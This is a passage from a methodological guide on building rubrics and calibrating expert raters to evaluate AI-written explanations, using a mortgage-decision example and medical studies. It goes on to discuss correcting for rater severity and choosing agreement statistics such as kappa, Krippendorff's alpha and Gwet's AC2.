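The scale ignores emphasis, so an explanation that mentions the debt ratio in passing after six minor points still scores 4. A lender who cares about this could require a main factor to come first for a 4 or 5. Some disagreement also remains at an earlier stage, because the two people who write the key may differ about what matters. But they can discuss it and settle it once per file, whereas raters who score alone never learn that they disagree.

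Decision appropriateness becomes two items. The first is whether the decision is right. The rater can answer it from the file alone, before reading any explanation, by choosing "approve", "deny" or "impossible to decide without more information". The researcher then compares each model's decision with that answer, so two models that make the same decision on a file get the same result on this item, however different their explanations are.

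The second item measures whether the reasons support the decision: "If everything in the explanation were true, and you knew nothing else, would you make this decision?"

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | Nearly any underwriter would make this decision for these reasons |
| 4 | Some underwriters would and some would not |
| 3 | The reasons point towards the decision but are not enough for it |
| 2 | The reasons have no bearing on the decision, or there are none |
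| 1 | The reasons point to the opposite decision |

With the key and the new anchors, Dana and Luis, the two invented loan officers, should both give the four explanations of that loan something like these scores:

| Explanation | Risk relevance | Decision | Reasons support the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old homes | 1 | Right | 2 |
| Savings | 4 | Wrong | 4 |
| Down payment | 2 | Right | 3 |
| Standards | 1 | Right | 2 |

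The savings explanation now scores well on its reasons and badly on its decision, a difference that a single appropriateness score could not show.

### When raters cannot judge

Without a "cannot judge" option, a rater who doesn't know will often choose the middle of the scale, and the analyst will read that as a moderate score. The option should record whether the item doesn't apply to the case, the file lacks the information, or the rater lacks the expertise. If many files lack the information, the fault is in the study's materials. An item that rarely applies may not be worth keeping.

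The five doctors who tested Bentheim and colleagues' instrument marked only 15 of 1,200 ratings as not applicable. The researchers left these out and recalculated the maximum possible score, so a letter lost no points for items that did not apply to it.

Raters can also disagree about whether an item applies. Before scoring "synthesized", raters using PDSQI-9 had to decide whether the notes contained anything for the model to synthesize. They all agreed on only 8.5% of 117 summaries. The option to mark an item as not applicable needs its own anchor, as in the risk relevance scale.

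### Piloting and testing

Pilot testing shows whether experts read the items as the developer meant them. Boateng and colleagues suggest interviewing 5 to 15 people over two or three rounds and having them think aloud as they answer. For a mortgage rubric, a few loan officers could score the same ten files, and the developer could rewrite any anchor they disagreed about. Bentheim and colleagues piloted their instrument on six letters that they did not use again, which prevents a developer from fitting the anchors to the test cases.

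To test whether scores fall when quality falls, the PDSQI-9 developers had language models summarise the notes of 200 patients and told them to include faults in many of the summaries. GPT-4o wrote 100, following a random selection of rules for good summaries and "anti-rules" that asked for faults such as omissions and invented facts. Two weaker models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3-8B, wrote 50 each and received only anti-rules.

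Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of these summaries after [training on shared examples]. A typical evaluation took about ten or eleven minutes, including reading the notes. The scores separated the summaries GPT-4o wrote without anti-rules from those of the two weaker models (p < 0.001).

This was an easy test because the groups differed in both model and instructions, whereas a developer usually wants to compare two fairly good models. A stricter test would worsen one quality at a time. For example, replacing the debt ratio in a good explanation with the age of nearby homes should lower the score for risk relevance but not for clarity. Scores on some PDSQI-9 attributes also varied little. No summary got a 1 for comprehensibility, and the median was 5, because even weak models told to write badly produce readable sentences.

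### What Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis show

The developers report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.879 as evidence that the attributes measure summary quality consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's, measures how strongly the items of an instrument rise and fall together. When all items have the same spread, it is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. With an average correlation of only 0.2, eight items give an alpha of 0.67 and thirty give 0.88, so a long questionnaire can score well even if its items have little in common. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure the right thing. If raters form one overall impression and repeat it under every heading, alpha goes up.

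There is a further problem with the 0.879. The developers also report how much of the variation in eight attributes follows a single shared pattern: 2.648 units out of 8. For standardised scores, this limits alpha to

(8/7) × (1 − 1/2.648) ≈ 0.71

The likely explanation is that they calculated alpha across raters instead of attributes. They list a separate alpha for each attribute, which makes sense only if the raters are the "items", and seven of the eight values are identical to the intraclass correlations beside them. If so, the 0.879 shows that the physicians' scores varied together, but is little evidence of whether scores on different attributes did. The limit of 0.71 comes from the data in the factor analysis, so a calculation on other data could differ.

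Factor analysis groups items whose scores move together and treats each group as a sign of an underlying factor. For PDSQI-9 it produced four factors, which together explained 58% of the variance. The largest combined "cited", "useful", "organized" and "succinct", and accounted for 39% of the explained variance, or 23% of the total. Two others consisted almost entirely of one attribute each, "comprehensible" and "accurate", and "thorough" dominated the fourth. A factor that rests on one attribute adds no information beyond the attribute's name. "Synthesized" did not fit well into any factor.

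The developers call the analysis confirmatory, which would mean they specified the groups beforehand and then tested them. But the output they report comes from an exploratory analysis, which finds whatever groups fit best. It used 118 summaries, fewer than the 200 to 300 observations that Boateng and colleagues suggest. The groups may also partly reflect the anti-rules, since a model that follows several of them at once will produce summaries that are bad in several ways.

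Factor analysis is still useful for spotting duplicates. If scores for risk relevance and explainability always rose and fell together, raters might not be distinguishing the two. But factor analysis cannot show whether two qualities occur together in the explanations or raters just fail to separate them, and it cannot reveal a quality that the rubric leaves out.

### Scales, shared criteria and case-specific rubrics

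PDSQI-9 uses mostly Likert scales, on which raters choose a point from low to high. The main alternative is a list of criteria that a text either meets or does not. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many.

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points, and any result below 0 counts as 0. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example in which a haemophilia patient is still bleeding and losing blood pressure. The criteria give 10 points for telling the user at once to call for help, −10 for failing to do so, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. The AI's answer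 mentioned fluids but neither of the other two, so it gets

(7 − 10) / (10 + 7 + 8) = −0.12

which becomes 0. One sentence telling the user to call for help would have raised the score to 17/25, or 68%.

Met/not-met criteria show exactly what went wrong, and each needs only a yes-or-no judgement, though that judgement can be hard. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases where two or more of them applied the same consensus criterion to the same answer. Differences between criteria explained less than 7% of the variation in disagreement, so better wording alone would probably not help much.

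Shared criteria also miss what is specific to a case. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the case's clinical content. The test gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten criteria, so that a few easy points don't look like partial success. A mortgage rubric with only generic criteria would similarly reward explanations for being polite, short and well organised.

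Research on medical training gives mixed evidence on whether checklists are more reliable than global ratings. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 doctors, the case-specific checklist was the least reliable format. Its scores barely correlated with those on a competency scale (0.13) or a global rating (0.19). The competency scale and global rating correlated at 0.85 with each other, perhaps partly because assessors recorded the same impression twice. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians doing heart scans, the checklist was more reliable than the global rating. Its items had five points instead of two, which the researchers think may have helped.

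*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) took the case-specific approach furthest. The researchers built rubrics for 823 medical visits or parts of visits to evaluate their AI system, which turns recordings of visits into notes. For each case, two clinicians each independently compared three to five AI-written notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote typically five weighted criteria. A model grader then scored the best and worst notes three times with the new rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest.

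Clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed, and the researchers used 1,646. With these, the best note beat the worst by a median of 82.9 points out of 100, but the acceptance rule had already removed any rubric with which the best note did not win. The agreement between two clinicians' rubrics for the same case is more informative. When both were used to rank ten new notes on that case, the median rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across seven versions of the system, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A case-specific rubric therefore depends a lot on who wrote it. Canvas Medical, which makes the system, funded the work.

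Writing a rubric saves time and money when there are many texts to score, because the model grader can apply it to any number of notes. An accepted rubric took about 18 minutes of a clinician's time, or $29.50. A language model wrote rubrics for about $0.02 each. On the first four versions, these agreed with clinicians' rubrics less well than clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. On the last three they agreed about equally well, but by then most notes scored near the maximum, which made them hard to rank. The time needed varies widely, though. The *ClinConsensus* physicians spent 8 to 16 hours per case, including writing the case and a reference answer.

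| Format | Example | Expert time | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored 1–5 scales | PDSQI-9 | About 11 minutes for every text | Which fact was wrong or missing |
| Shared met/not-met criteria | HealthBench's consensus criteria | One short judgement per criterion and text | Degrees of quality and details of the case |
| Case-specific rubrics | Shah and colleagues | About 18 minutes per rubric, then none with a model grader | Comparability between cases and authors |

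For a study like the mortgage one, with a few dozen files and two models, anchored scales with a short key for each file seem the best compromise. The key supplies the case-specific knowledge, and the shared anchors keep a 4 on one file comparable to a 4 on another. A developer who plans to test a new version every week has more reason to write full case-specific rubrics, provided the model grader applies them as an expert would.

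### Critical errors and total scores

In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians scored AI-written notes from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including freedom from hallucinations. The researchers added the scores into a total between 9 and 45. A note full of invented facts but otherwise perfect would get 41, which is higher than the 36 for a note with 4s throughout.

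A flag is a yes/no item for an error so serious that good scores elsewhere cannot make up for it. Tam and colleagues found that health researchers often record logical errors this way, as present or absent, while they score relevance and clarity on Likert scales. A mortgage rubric needs at least two flags, one for a ground that the lender may not legally use and one for a false statement that would change the decision if it were true. The study should report the number of flagged explanations for each model next to the average scores. It should not settle flags by majority vote, because if only one of three loan officers notices an illegal ground, the other two have probably missed it. Someone can usually tell who is right by checking the file again.

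Adding up the remaining dimensions makes sense only if a strength in one can compensate for a weakness in another. Clear writing does not compensate for irrelevant reasons, so the dimensions of a mortgage rubric are better reported separately. Bentheim and colleagues calculate a total, but describe it as a practical summary, not a measure of one underlying quality. They gave more weight to items that doctors had rated as important and agreed about. The weights made little difference, as weighted and unweighted totals correlated at 0.975 and never differed by more than 4.7 percentage points.

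## Recruiting and calibrating professional raters

Writing a key for each mortgage file takes two people who can underwrite a loan, and applying the rubric takes several more. A researcher has to find these people, check that they know the work, and get them to use the scale the same way.

### Who counts as an expert

Cheng and colleagues chose three people from mortgage origination because people like them would read the explanations in practice. That is a sensible start, but origination includes several jobs. Loan officers deal with borrowers and put applications together. Underwriters check whether a loan meets the lender's standards and, at many lenders, make the final decision, so they are better judges of which facts should decide an application. Many US loan officers also earn commission on each loan that closes, which could make them more sympathetic to reasons for approval.

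Anyone can look up a US loan officer's licence and past employers in NMLS Consumer Access, a free public register, but a licence proves little. Underwriters who work for a lender usually need no licence, so a researcher has to rely on a work email address, a reference or a short interview. A qualifying test also helps, because a working underwriter should quickly notice that a file has no debt-to-income figure. Remote candidates could get the answer from a chatbot, so giving the test on a video call is safer.

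Recent practice matters because lending rules change, but long experience may matter less. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* tested PDSQI-9, the instrument for rating AI-written summaries of medical notes, with five physicians who had one to five years of postgraduate experience and two who had at least ten. It reports no significant difference between the two groups' scores (p = 0.187). The comparison covered only 48 summaries, so it could easily have missed a small difference, but it suggests that not every rater needs long experience.

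The easiest place to find experts is the researchers' own institution. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, compared six models' answers to 20 questions about a rare disease of the optic nerves and spinal cord. Their raters were two ophthalmologists and a neurologist, all specialists in neuro-ophthalmology with 11 to 18 years of experience. The paper lists each rater's degree, title, field and years of practice, which more studies should do. But all three raters worked at the same hospital as several of the researchers, and they had helped choose the questions.

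Colleagues recruited as raters may share local habits and may guess which result the researchers hope for. This was probably a minor problem for Li and colleagues, who were comparing other companies' models. It is more serious when a developer tests its own tuned model. In that case, the developer should look for raters at other lenders or through a professional association, and exclude employees, customers and anyone who helped write the training data.

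Raters' pay should not depend on the result, and the study report should state what they were paid. Paying per explanation rewards haste, so paying by the hour is better. Researchers can also time the professionals, as Cheng and colleagues did with members of the public.

### Matching the rater to the dimension

No single profession can judge everything in a mortgage explanation.

| What to judge | Who can judge it |
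|---|---|
| Whether the reasons are relevant and the decision is right | Underwriters |
| Whether the figures match the file | Any careful reader |
| Whether a ground is illegal | Fair-lending compliance staff |
| Whether the explanation helps to review a file | Whoever reviews files at that lender |
| Whether an applicant will understand it | People who might apply for a mortgage |
| Whether it gives the model's real reasons | Nobody, from the text alone |

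Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, show how much the choice of raters can matter. They took 20 exchanges in which a user had asked an AI system about a loan decision or an estimate of diabetes risk. For each question they had two answers, one from a fixed template and one that a GPT-4-series model wrote from the same information. Nine AI experts and eleven lay people scored the answers from 1 to 5, though not everyone scored all 20 pairs. On coherence, plausibility and usefulness, both groups gave the language model higher scores. On factual correctness they went in opposite directions:

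| Raters | Template | Language model | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.54 | 3.82 | < 0.01 |
| Lay people | 3.59 | 3.79 | 0.42 |

The study is good evidence that experts noticed errors that lay people mostly missed. It is weak evidence that lay people found the language model more accurate, because the difference in their judgments could easily be due to chance.

The experts' scores for the language model and the template differed most on answers based on charts of SHAP contributions. The language model sometimes got the direction of the bars wrong, and the experts gave its answers 2.35, compared with 4.55 for the template. Lay people also scored the language model lower on these answers, but by much less (3.29 against 3.91). When the answers drew on written background knowledge, neither group saw much difference in accuracy.

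Individual scores for factual correctness were very unreliable. Feustel and colleagues found that even the three most consistent experts agreed barely more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.018). The finding is based on averages of about 125 ratings, and a study with thirty ratings might have missed it.

The experts in this study were AI researchers and practitioners, not lenders or doctors, so a loan officer with twenty years' experience would have counted as a layperson. The experts' advantage was probably that they knew how to read a SHAP chart.

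Professionals can also misjudge what is clear to the public. Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 answer questions from 120 women who had recently given birth. Three clinicians, each with more than 15 years' experience, rated DeepSeek's answers more readable (4.60 against 4.02). The women rated the two about equally easy to understand (4.00 and 4.03). The clinicians also agreed with one another much less about readability than about correctness, completeness, helpfulness or safety.

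Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch when their specialists rated Gemini's answers the most readable, although a readability tool rated DeepSeek's easier to read. The researchers suggest that the specialists preferred the precise terms and orderly argument of professional writing. Cheng and colleagues were therefore right to have professionals rate the explanations for loan officers and members of the public rate the messages to applicants.

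### What the raters' time costs

At PDSQI-9's median of about 11 minutes per evaluation, a rater who scores 100 pairs of explanations needs

200 × 11 = 2,200 minutes, or about 37 hours.

Shah and colleagues' figure of $29.50 for 18 minutes of a clinician's time comes to almost $100 an hour. Loan professionals may charge less, but $100 is a convenient rate for a rough budget:

| | Three raters | Six raters |
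|---|---|---|
| Scoring, at 11 minutes per explanation | 110 hours, $11,000 | 220 hours, $22,000 |
| Scoring, at 11 minutes per pair | 55 hours, $5,500 | 110 hours, $11,000 |
| Calibration, at four hours per rater | 12 hours, $1,200 | 24 hours, $2,400 |

The second row is probably closer for mortgages, because the rater reads each file only once for both explanations, and files like those in the mortgage study are much shorter than the PDSQI-9 notes, which had a median of almost 3,000 words. But a median understates the total time when some evaluations take very long, and a quarter of the junior physicians' evaluations took 15 minutes or more.

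These demands help explain why health studies often have five raters or fewer. Few working professionals will spend a full week rating for a researcher. Each expert in the mortgage study scored ten pairs, which would take less than four hours even at the slower rate.

Not every rater has to read every explanation. The PDSQI-9 developers calculated that, with at least five raters, each had to complete 84 evaluations to estimate agreement with reasonable precision. Six loan professionals could therefore all score the same 42 pairs (84 explanations) and divide the other 58 pairs among themselves. At 11 minutes per explanation, this would take 114 hours, only slightly more than three raters would need to read all 100 pairs. However, only one professional would rate each of the 58 divided pairs.

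### Calibration step by step

Calibration starts with exemplars, which are explanations that senior professionals have already scored. For PDSQI-9, three senior physicians scored three cases. A mortgage study probably needs more exemplars, perhaps eight, so that raters see an example of most anchors. The exemplars should come from files outside the study and include good and bad explanations from both models. If every exemplar with a 5 came from the tuned model, raters could learn to recognise and reward its style.

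The raters then discuss the exemplars in a live session. Li and colleagues held such a session and gave each expert a manual that described the dimensions, with examples and advice on interpreting the answers. Zhao and colleagues had their clinicians discuss sample answers at different score levels. Even professionals may need more than written anchors. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, specialist search-dog handlers received written descriptions of the performance levels, and the researchers concluded that some handlers also needed to discuss the levels and see examples of them.

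After the PDSQI-9 session, raters had several days to practice using the instrument, ask questions and point out disagreements. Each then scored three more cases alone. The developers report that the raters reached agreement before starting on the full set, but they don't give a figure.

It is better to state the level of agreement raters must reach before training ends, because readers can then judge whether it was strict enough. In *Does the Medium Matter?*, a study of medical students' reflective writing, five teachers scored two essays, compared their scores, and clarified the definitions with the people who had written the rubric. They then scored ten essays independently, discussed the differences and revised their scoring notes, and repeated this with ten more. Training ended when the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between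 the essays, reached 0.80.

Ten essays give a very rough estimate of agreement, so a team that stops as soon as it passes 0.80 will sometimes stop because of a lucky batch. A fresh batch would test whether the agreement lasts. Raters can also agree with one another and all be wrong, so a mortgage study should also compare each rater's scores with the senior underwriters'. It might admit raters who are within one point of those scores on nine out of ten practice explanations and who catch every illegal ground. Anyone who fails can practise again. If researchers drop someone who fails twice, they should report it, because removing people who disagree makes the remaining panel look more reliable.

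After calibration, raters work alone. Li and colleagues told their experts not to discuss the answers. They also hid the models' names and gave each expert the answers in a different random order.

Raters' standards can still drift as they get tired or get used to weak explanations. Researchers can detect this by hiding repeated explanations in the later batches. Repeating 10 of 200 explanations adds at most two hours of work per rater. If the second scores average 0.4 points below the first, the rater has probably become harsher. Drift does little harm to a comparison if raters always see both models' explanations together, but much more if they score the baseline one week and the tuned model the next.

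### How well training works

Personnel psychologists call this kind of calibration frame-of-reference training. They developed it in the 1980s for managers who rate employees, as an alternative to warning raters about common errors such as leniency. The trainer explains each dimension, the group discusses what different levels of performance look like, and the raters practise rating and learn how close their scores came to the reference scores.

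*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the available studies and found that the training makes ratings more accurate. The gain depends on how researchers measure accuracy. It was among the largest for Borman's differential accuracy, which is how closely a rater's scores on a dimension track the reference scores across the people being rated. This is encouraging for model comparisons, where telling better explanations from worse ones matters more than getting the average level right.

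*Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* (Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 36 physical therapists. They watched videos of a student testing a patient's hip strength and scored 15 items from 0 to 2. None had assessed students in this type of exam before. The training group had two 90-minute online sessions, and the control group only studied the rubric. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the correct scores, using weighted kappa. This statistic penalises large errors more than small ones, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

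| Therapists | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, trained | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| All, control | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Less accurate at the start, trained | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Less accurate at the start, control | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| More accurate at the start, trained | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| More accurate at the start, control | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

These therapists had 5 to 20 years of clinical experience, but most were only moderately accurate at rating before training, so experience in a job doesn't guarantee skill at scoring it. Training brought the weaker raters up to the level of the stronger ones. It did not improve the stronger ones, but there were only 11 of them.

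The result after one month is less convincing than it looks, because the training group had rewatched and discussed two of the three test videos during the sessions. The test straight after training used new videos, so its gap between 0.72 and 0.60 is the fairer measure of the benefit.

Training does not always help. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training had no significant effect. Other trials in medical education have also found no benefit more often than a benefit. One possible reason is that surgeons already share a clear idea of a good knot, whereas professionals have had little chance to form a shared idea of a good AI explanation. If so, calibration should help more with explanations than with knots, but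 I know of no trial that has tested this.

Psychologists have also found that training mainly changes how raters score poor performances, which untrained raters tend to score too generously. Practice files should therefore include plenty of bad explanations, especially fluent ones.

### Correcting for severity afterwards

Some differences between raters remain even after good training, as Ong and Somay point out in *Identifying and evaluating rater effects*. The simplest is severity, or how harshly a rater scores. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), two psychiatrists scored the same AI responses after a 90-minute calibration session, and their averages still differed, at 4.19 and 3.64.

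Differences in severity between raters need not affect a comparison of two models if every rater scores both. Suppose that Dana, one of the two invented loan officers, scores everything half a point higher than Luis. If both score the baseline and the tuned model on the same files, Dana's averages might be 3.2 and 4.2, and Luis's 2.7 and 3.7, a gain of one point in each case. In the mortgage study every expert scored both explanations of each file, so severity alone cannot account for the gains. Severity does affect the scores themselves, and three harsher professionals might have given the tuned model 3.4 for decision appropriateness instead of 3.9.

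Comparisons between models go wrong when different people score each model. If Luis scores one version in spring and Dana, a more generous rater, scores the next in autumn, the average could rise from 3.7 to 4.2 even though the explanations are equally good. To find the error, the developer needs both raters to score some of the same explanations.

The many-facet Rasch model is a standard way to make the correction. It treats each score as the result of several influences, or facets, which here are the explanation, the dimension and the rater:

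log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below. B is the quality of the explanation, D is how hard it is to score well on the dimension, C is the rater's severity, and Fₖ is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. These four values are measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds. Software finds the values that best fit all the scores, and can then calculate the score each explanation would have received from a rater of average severity.

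Suppose Dana's severity is −0.5 and Luis's is +0.5, and the four steps from 1 to 5 have difficulties of −3, −1, 1 and 3. Take an average explanation for which B − D is 0.5. For the step from 3 to 4, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 for Dana, who is therefore as likely to give a 4 as a 3. For Luis it is 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −1, which makes a 3 about 2.7 times as likely as a 4. Working through all five scores gives these averages:

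| Explanation | B − D | Dana's expected score | Luis's expected score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Good | 2.5 | 4.40 | 3.98 | 0.42 |
| Excellent | 4.5 | 4.88 | 4.71 | 0.17 |

The gap shrinks near the top of the scale because neither rater can give more than 5. Adding half a point to all of Luis's scores would therefore overcorrect his scores for the best explanations. The Rasch model avoids this by making the correction in logits.

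The basic model assumes that a rater is equally severe on every dimension and with every explanation. If Luis is harsh only about missing debt figures, a single severity value will misrepresent his scores. The software can flag scores that fit badly, but a researcher still has to find out why. The model also needs enough shared explanations to connect the raters. If Dana and Luis never score the same explanations, the model cannot separate a rater's leniency from the quality of the explanations that rater scored.

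A mixed-effects model is an alternative that can include facts about the raters. *Taking Rater Exposure to Trainees Into Account When Explaining Rater Variability* proposes one for clinical assessments, with terms for each rater's role and experience. In a mortgage study with enough raters, this kind of model could show whether underwriters give lower scores than loan officers.

### Whose standard the raters learn

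One objection to calibration is that it teaches experts to repeat the researchers' opinions. The three physicians who trained the PDSQI-9 raters had also helped to design the instrument. The link was even closer in *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, where three developers of an instrument for rating doctors' teaching agreed on the correct scores for three training videos. One of the team then trained six paediatricians in a three-hour workshop, and the researchers measured how much more accurate they became by comparing their scores with the developers' own.

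Training raters can bias the ratings when the researchers also built the model. If Cheng and colleagues had trained their raters to prefer the short explanations they wanted from the model, the tuned model could have scored higher simply for matching that preference.

Calibration can also suppress useful knowledge. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing doctors' clinical skills, notes that assessors' habits come from their own training and practice, and are not necessarily unhelpful if good evidence supports them. An underwriter who has seen many self-employed borrowers default may be right to weigh unstable income more heavily than the key does.

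The best reply is that calibration can clarify what the words mean without dictating the verdict. For example, telling Dana and Luis that risk relevance excludes omissions removes one source of confusion without interfering with their professional judgement. The reply is weaker for the reference scores, which do contain a judgement about which facts matter. Underwriters who did not help build the model should therefore set those scores, and raters should be able to challenge them. The teachers in *Does the Medium Matter?* revised their scoring notes after each discussion, so the standard changed as well as the raters.

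Researchers can also check whether calibration created their result. Each rater scores ten pairs before the training session, using only the one-line definitions, and ten different pairs after it, with the two sets assigned at random. If the tuned model leads by a similar margin both times, calibration is unlikely to explain the lead. If it leads only after the session, the raters may have learned to see real faults or to share the developers' preferences, and outside underwriters would have to look at the explanations to tell which.

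## Measuring agreement between raters

After calibration, researchers usually calculate an agreement coefficient to check whether the raters now apply the rubric in the same way. This only works if the raters have scored some of the same explanations. If the three loan professionals in the mortgage study read thirty different files, researchers can't calculate how much they agreed.

Several coefficients are in common use, and they can give very different values for the same scores. In one set of medical ratings described below, one coefficient is 0.02 and another is 0.88.

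### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of explanations to which two raters give the same score. With three or more raters, it is usually the share of all pairs of raters who match. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one answer is very common. The mortgage experts chose the tuned model's explanation in 80% of comparisons. Two raters who each chose it for a random 80% of files would both choose the tuned model on 64% of files (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose the baseline on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance.

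Cohen's kappa removes this luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same proportions of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa below 0 means the raters agree less often than expected by chance. If the two people agreed on 84% of files, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If kappa were 0, they would still agree that the tuned model was better, since both chose it 80% of the time, but they would disagree about which files were the exceptions.

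Cohen's kappa fits two raters who both score every explanation in categories without an order, such as "approve", "deny" and "impossible to decide". On a scale from 1 to 5 it is too crude, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, scores of i and j on a scale with k points earn

w = 1 − |i − j| / (k − 1)

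so on a five-point scale, scores one point apart earn 0.75 and scores two points apart earn 0.5. Quadratic weights square the fraction, which raises these credits to 0.94 and 0.75. The rest of the formula stays the same, with average credit in place of the share of exact matches. A study should state which weights it used, because quadratic weights usually give the higher figure.

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two oncologists reviewed the verdicts of an automatic scorer, which had marked language models' answers to cancer-treatment questions as incorrect, partial or correct. The oncologists agreed on 22 of the 25 items they both reviewed (88%), with a linearly weighted kappa of 0.757. In all three disagreements, one accepted "partial" and the other raised it to "correct". With so few items, the true rate of agreement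 could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. Both oncologists also saw the scorer's verdict before giving their own, which probably made their answers more similar, and kappa does not correct for this.

### More than two raters

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more raters. For each explanation, the researcher works out what share of the rater pairs agree, and pₒ is the average of these shares. The chance term pₑ is calculated from all the raters' pooled answers. The raters can change from one explanation to the next, as long as the number per explanation stays the same. This suits a lender that sends each decision to three underwriters from a pool of eight. Like Cohen's original version, Fleiss' kappa ignores how far apart the scores are.

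Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores of the same explanation, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the data, whichever explanations they belong to. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, the usual measure is the squared difference. For ordered scales, one measure is based on how many of the scores in the data lie between the two being compared.

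Suppose Dana and Luis score four explanations. Dana gives 5, 4, 2 and 1, and Luis gives 4, 4, 1 and 1. They differ by one point on two of the four, so the average squared difference between their scores, Dₒ, is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. The average squared difference between all pairs of the eight scores is 5.57. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5/5.57 = 0.91.

Krippendorff's alpha is the safest default for a rating study with missing scores, because it can handle them and works with any number of raters. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends also reporting Fleiss' kappa for ordered scales. If alpha is much higher than kappa, most disagreements are by only one point.

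A single coefficient for a whole panel can hide one unusual rater. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 language models the same 30 messages, one per day, from an invented user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Four trained psychology students then rated how far each reply recognised the problem, from 1 (taking the user's claims at face value) to 4 (consistently treating them as a clinical matter). Alpha was 0.761. Weighted kappa for each pair of raters was between 0.91 and 0.95 among three of the students, but only about 0.69 between each of them and the fourth, who gave higher scores on average. Caban objects, with some reason, to averaging such pairwise values into one number, but listing them takes little effort and shows which raters disagree.

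### When almost every score is the same

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 explanations is appropriate. Both call 90 of them appropriate. They split on the other 10, with each rater calling five of them inappropriate that the other accepts. They agree on 90%. Each has said "appropriate" 95 times, so

pₑ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

Krippendorff's alpha is also about −0.05. If the raters had instead both accepted 45, both rejected 45 and split on 10, they would still have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.8.

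Gwet's AC2 is a popular remedy. It keeps kappa's formula, including the partial credit for near misses, but estimates chance agreement differently:

pₑ = T × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q(q − 1))

where πₖ is the share of all scores that fall in category k, q is the number of categories, and T is the sum of the credits for every possible pair of scores. In the example, T and q are both 2, so pₑ is only 0.095 and the coefficient is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89.

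Bentheim and colleagues calculated both alpha and AC2 when five doctors scored 20 hospital discharge letters:

| Domain | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical content | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Structure and organisation | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Language and clarity | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The two coefficients rank the domains in exactly opposite order. Nearly all the letters were well written, averaging 87% of the possible points for language with little variation. The doctors therefore gave similar scores, but these were almost useless for telling which letters were better written.

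AC2 is the better measure of how close the scores are, and alpha is the better measure of whether the scores distinguish one text from another. Comparing explanations requires scores that distinguish them, so a high AC2 is not enough. In the example with 100 explanations, two raters who each rejected five at random, without reading any, would on average agree on 90.5% and get a Gwet coefficient of 0.90. But a kappa near zero doesn't prove that the raters were careless, because there were few bad explanations to find.

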